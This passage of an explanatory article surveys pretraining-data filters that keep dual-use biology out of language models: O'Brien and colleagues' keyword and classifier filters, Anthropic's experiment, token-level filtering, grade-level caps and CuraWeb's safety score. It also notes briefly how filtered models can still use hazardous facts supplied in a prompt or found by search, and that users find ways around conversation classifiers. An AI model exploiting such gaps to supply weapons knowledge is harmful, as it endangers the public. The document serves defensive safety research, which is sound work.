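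The team compared two hazard filters. The stricter one removes every document that the keyword list flags, about 8% of the web text. The milder one removes a flagged document only if ModernBERT also puts the probability of proxy knowledge above 0.0105. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and this setting removed about 5% of the annealing mix. If those probabilities were accurate, using this threshold would amount to counting one missed document as 94 times as bad as the loss of a harmless one, though the team didn't derive the threshold from that ratio.

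Building the milder filter and running it on all the text took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. By the team's figures, about 70% of that went into preparing ModernBERT and its training examples. Running the filter took only about 0.25% of the model's training compute, because the keyword list had already cleared more than 90% of documents.

The table shows how the models did on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio and on MMLU. Guessing yields about 25% on all three.

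| Filter in main stage | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, 868 hard-to-guess questions | WMDP-Bio, options not shown together | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keywords | Keywords and ModernBERT | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Keywords and ModernBERT | Keywords and ModernBERT | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Keywords and ModernBERT | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

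The model in the third row beat random guessing by half as much as the unfiltered model did on the first exam, and by 84% less on the second. Its MMLU score was almost the same as the unfiltered model's. These results are evidence against the fifth claim in the chain, that a hazard filter can't remove the hazardous part without losing much of the quality filter's benefit.

Using the keyword list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The loss of virology and medical genetics can't explain the whole drop. If the 57 subjects count equally, scores on those two would each have had to fall by 49 points, which is more than a model at this level could lose. The keyword list therefore probably removed useful text on other subjects too.

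Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The model in the fourth row trained on more harmless text than the one in the third, yet it scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU. The third combination could therefore easily lower the score by a full point instead of a tenth of one. Even a one-point loss would be small compared with the four points that Penedo and colleagues' smaller model gained from educational filtering.

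O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with ModernBERT's threshold at 0.5, which removed less than 1% of the web text. They released the model but left it out of their comparison of filters. Its scores would show how much a developer can reduce the hazard while removing very little biology.

### Why the team replaced what it removed

Most of the documents the filters removed from the annealing mix were research papers. Replacing them with ordinary web pages would have left less science in the mix. The model might then have done worse at biology in general, and the team could not have told whether the loss came from removing hazardous facts or from training on fewer papers.

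When they used the milder filter for annealing, O'Brien and colleagues therefore replaced the removed papers with documents that the keyword list had flagged but ModernBERT had classified as harmless. These documents are close in subject to the removed papers. The replacement makes the two filters harder to compare, because the better MMLU score in the third row could come from more precise removal, the extra science, or both.

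The team also checked whether the filtered models scored low only because they had been trained on fewer biology exam questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the 868 hard-to-guess questions, so the gap stayed at nearly ten points. This suggests that the filtered models' low scores are more likely due to a lack of biology knowledge than to a lack of practice with exam questions.

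The filtered models also resisted later retraining on hazardous text for much longer than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

### What a filter can't prevent

O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models hazard questions with the relevant abstract in the prompt, and showed that the models can still use facts they never learned. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the added danger may be limited. But Zhang and colleagues' study of novices suggests that a model's help with public text can matter.

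The team found that circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, partly fixes this weakness. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the questions even when given the abstract. A company that runs its own models could even use the weakness to control access, by giving approved researchers a model connected to a database of dual-use papers and everyone else the same model without it.

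Besides removing hazardous papers, the researchers had a language model rewrite such papers to contain false statements, and added the rewritten versions to the annealing text. Models trained on this text often scored higher on the hazard exams than models trained on filtered text alone. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, a quality filter that admits more biology could also raise exam scores without adding true specialist knowledge.

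All of these models trained on text that DCLM's classifier had selected, so the experiment measures the hazard filter's effect but not the quality filter's. Separating the two effects would take four models trained on the same crawl, one with neither filter, one with only the quality filter, one with only the hazard filter, and one with both. Comparing them would show whether quality filtering raises scores on WMDP-Bio and whether a hazard filter cancels any increase. O'Brien and colleagues' models each took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, so training four would be expensive for a university but not for a large developer.

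### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test at Anthropic, using a hazard filter that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered, and drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples.

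On questions from the WMDP benchmark, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures the loss against the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that figure is a standard error, the relative reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. O'Brien and colleagues' best result on their 868 questions is 50% by the same measure. The two studies used different questions, filters and models, so the difference doesn't show that one filter is better. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove. This makes Anthropic's result weak evidence about stronger models.

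At the threshold Anthropic chose, performance did not drop significantly on any test of harmless abilities. When the researchers set the threshold to remove more text, performance fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material the filter targets.

Their comparison of classifiers shows that a hazard filter built from accurate classifiers can still fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, was best at telling harmful from harmless text, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the smaller classifier. With this two-step filter, the score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling.

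Chen and colleagues think the test documents may be the cause, because language models wrote them and they may have differed too much from real training text. A hazard classifier's accuracy on an artificial test is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents. If one paragraph of a long paper is hazardous, such a filter either discards the harmless text too or keeps the hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead.

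The models were too small to reveal differences in dangerous abilities, so medicine served as a stand-in. The goal was to train a model with little knowledge of medicine that still had knowledge of biology. A small classifier labels each token using the text before and after it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Tokens labeled medical are either kept as context, without training the model to predict them, or replaced with a placeholder.

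The researchers used 521-million-parameter models to test filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect scores in other subjects.

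The paper estimates that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure may be imprecise. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If computing grows with the square of model size, as is usual when data and model grow together, the largest model used about 870 times as much as the smallest, so a factor of 7,000 would require extending the trend below the smallest model.

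Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu because even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary FineWeb had done poorly on the relevant exams. They don't give the scores, so this evidence is informal, but it suggests that the larger share of health and science text in educationally filtered data leads to more medical knowledge, at least in small models.

Medicine may not be a good stand-in for hazardous biology. It makes up a large part of FineWeb-Edu, whereas dual-use biology is rare, so it is harder to pick out precisely. Experts also disagree more about which virology is dangerous than about which text is medical.

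### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions, not answer them with nonsense. A model never trained on a subject might not recognise dangerous questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others.

The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused unrelated questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering helps because a model can easily distinguish text it has trained on from text it hasn't. The drawback is that the model is poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily have it answer some kinds of medical question and refuse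 the rest.

Work on toxic language had given more reason to worry. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues studied quality and toxicity filters and found a trade-off between performance on standard tests and the risk of toxic output, an early example of two filters having opposing effects. Rathi and Radford also cite the study for its finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

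O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible hypothesis for why the results for biology are better. A model can be rude using words that it learned from harmless text, so removing rude pages doesn't remove the ability. Specialist biology depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct them.

### Narrow and broad removal

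Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a more sceptical account on X, explaining why the company had decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons.

Wei acknowledged that filtering has one main attraction, which is that nobody can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it, even by tricking the model or stealing a copy. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what Anthropic's models could do in these fields, and broader removal gave mixed results. Wei expected that a more effective filter would have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content,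 because it can update them when users find ways around them.

O'Brien, speaking personally, welcomed the account but replied that it left out what others would need to judge it. Wei had not said how much harmless knowledge the models lost, whether the filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages, or which tests the company used. The account also did not make clear whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien asked in particular whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text. In O'Brien's project, adding general biology had made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge.

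They disagree partly because they apply different standards. Wei asks whether a capable model with search tools would still substantially help someone building a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether a much smaller model, which anyone can download and modify, has stored certain facts. A filter could easily keep those facts out of the smaller model without preventing the more capable one from helping. Open models also have no company checking their conversations, so a filter that adds little to Anthropic's protection could add much more to an open model's.

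Wei's account may also fit Anthropic's published experiment better than it first appears. Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which could reasonably be called small. Wei gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the two descriptions concern the same results.

Model size also matters to the dispute, because a larger model might infer missing specialist facts from general biology. The textbook-like prose that a quality filter favours could then partly undo a hazard filter. Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they tested this only up to 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien said that researchers had lacked the computing power to study the trend at larger sizes. The leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so Wei's brief account is some of the only public information about filtering at that scale.

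O'Brien also proposed a way to build the two-tier access that Li, Pan and colleagues had suggested. A developer could train one model on filtered text for general release, then train a copy further on the removed papers and give registered scientists access to it. The filtering would then mainly hinder research by scientists who can't or won't register.

### Limiting a subject or an educational level

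A developer could also leave out the hazard classifier and cap the amount of data from each topic, which would limit how much biology the quality filter lets in. *Olmo 3*'s developers already set each topic's share of their corpus, so they could hold biology at its original share if they labelled it separately.

But a cap doesn't distinguish harmless biology from hazardous biology. In the invented example with *Q* at 3, a hazard threshold of 0.5 reduces the hazardous pages from 50 to 15 and removes 30 harmless ones. A cap that removed pages at random would have to remove 70% of all biology, including 665 harmless pages, to get the same reduction in hazardous pages. A cap that kept the pages with the highest educational scores might do better, because those pages are more likely to be school-level. None of the experiments described here tested a topic cap as a safety measure.

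Capping the educational level targets specialist knowledge more directly. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version in *LittleLearner*, cutting FineWeb-Edu down to material that American children learn by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11, and training a 5-billion-parameter model on the remaining 88 billion tokens. They wanted to study how models learn, not to make them safer.

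They estimate that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a large language model would have cost about $46 million, so they used a series of cheaper filters. The first removes pages with too many words that people usually learn after age 12. Two classifiers then estimate each page's grade level. The more accurate one runs only on pages that pass the cheaper filters. Further rules remove pages with advanced mathematical notation or terms typical of higher grades.

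On a set of texts with known grade levels, the pipeline kept none of the material above fifth grade. It also rejected about 65% of the elementary school texts, especially longer ones with harder words. Li, Zeller and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted a sharp boundary. A strict hazard threshold involves the same trade-off, but in a much less severe form.

The boundary held, in that the model did reasonably well on elementary science questions but far worse on harder ones. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment, it replied that this is "a cat with two faces". In mathematics, larger models did only slightly better on material just above the boundary and hardly any better beyond that. Further training and worked examples in the prompt didn't close the gap either.

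These results support the view that a model can't easily go beyond what its training text covers. However, they are not a direct test of dangerous knowledge, and a 5-billion-parameter model may be much worse than a leading one at inferring missing facts. The method would be far too broad as a hazard filter, since it removes text on nearly everything a nurse or biology student would want to ask about.

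The comparison model, which had the same design but trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu, did about as well on the harder science questions as on the elementary ones. FineWeb-Edu evidently contains plenty of science above grade-school level, so developers can't rely on its rating prompt to keep out more advanced material.

### When safety is one of the quality scores

A third possibility is to make safety one of several quality scores. *CuraWeb* uses nine scores, including one for safety, and its pipeline removes any page that falls below the minimum for safety, writing, coherence or completeness. This has the same form as the joint rule. It is a better design than adding the safety score to the others, because a dangerous page could then pass by being well written.

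Li, Zhou and colleagues define unsafe content as serious cases of cheating, drugs, gambling, pornography, violence, horror, illegal transactions and similar problems. The safety score's weakness is that this list omits dual-use biology. A research paper on how a virus spreads would normally count as safe, and it could earn high scores for knowledge and reasoning.

The later steps favour such pages. When the developers select text for its value and variety, health becomes the largest category, at 9.1% of the corpus, and science rises to 7.8%. Both shares are well below the 17.6% health and 19.0% science they measured in FineWeb-Edu. Yet they also report that *CuraWeb* has a larger share of biological science than FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or the other corpora in the comparison. They give no biology figures in the text, so the size of the difference is unclear. If the result is right, a corpus with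 much less science overall can still have a larger share of biology.

A developer could extend the safety score by adding dual-use biology to the instructions for the language model that rates the training examples. Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that such instructions are hard to write. The developer would also need many labelled examples of the rare, technical cases, because a random sample of web pages would contain few of them.

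### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. These filters can have targets as different as abusive language and weapons, so the statement doesn't mean that most developers remove dual-use biology.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how well it worked. One of the documents they cite is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Even with this filtering, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections.

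In their post, Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's methods in more detail, but they report an experiment and don't specify which released models, if any, were trained on data filtered this way. Without such information, outsiders can't tell whether a model contains little information about a dangerous subject, or contains it but has been trained to refuse to share it.

Open corpora are easier to check. The published recipes for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM include no step that removes dual-use biology, and *CuraWeb*'s safety score doesn't clearly cover it. Developers who train on these corpora have to add a hazard filter themselves. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models for this kind of filtering but withheld the documents their filter removed.
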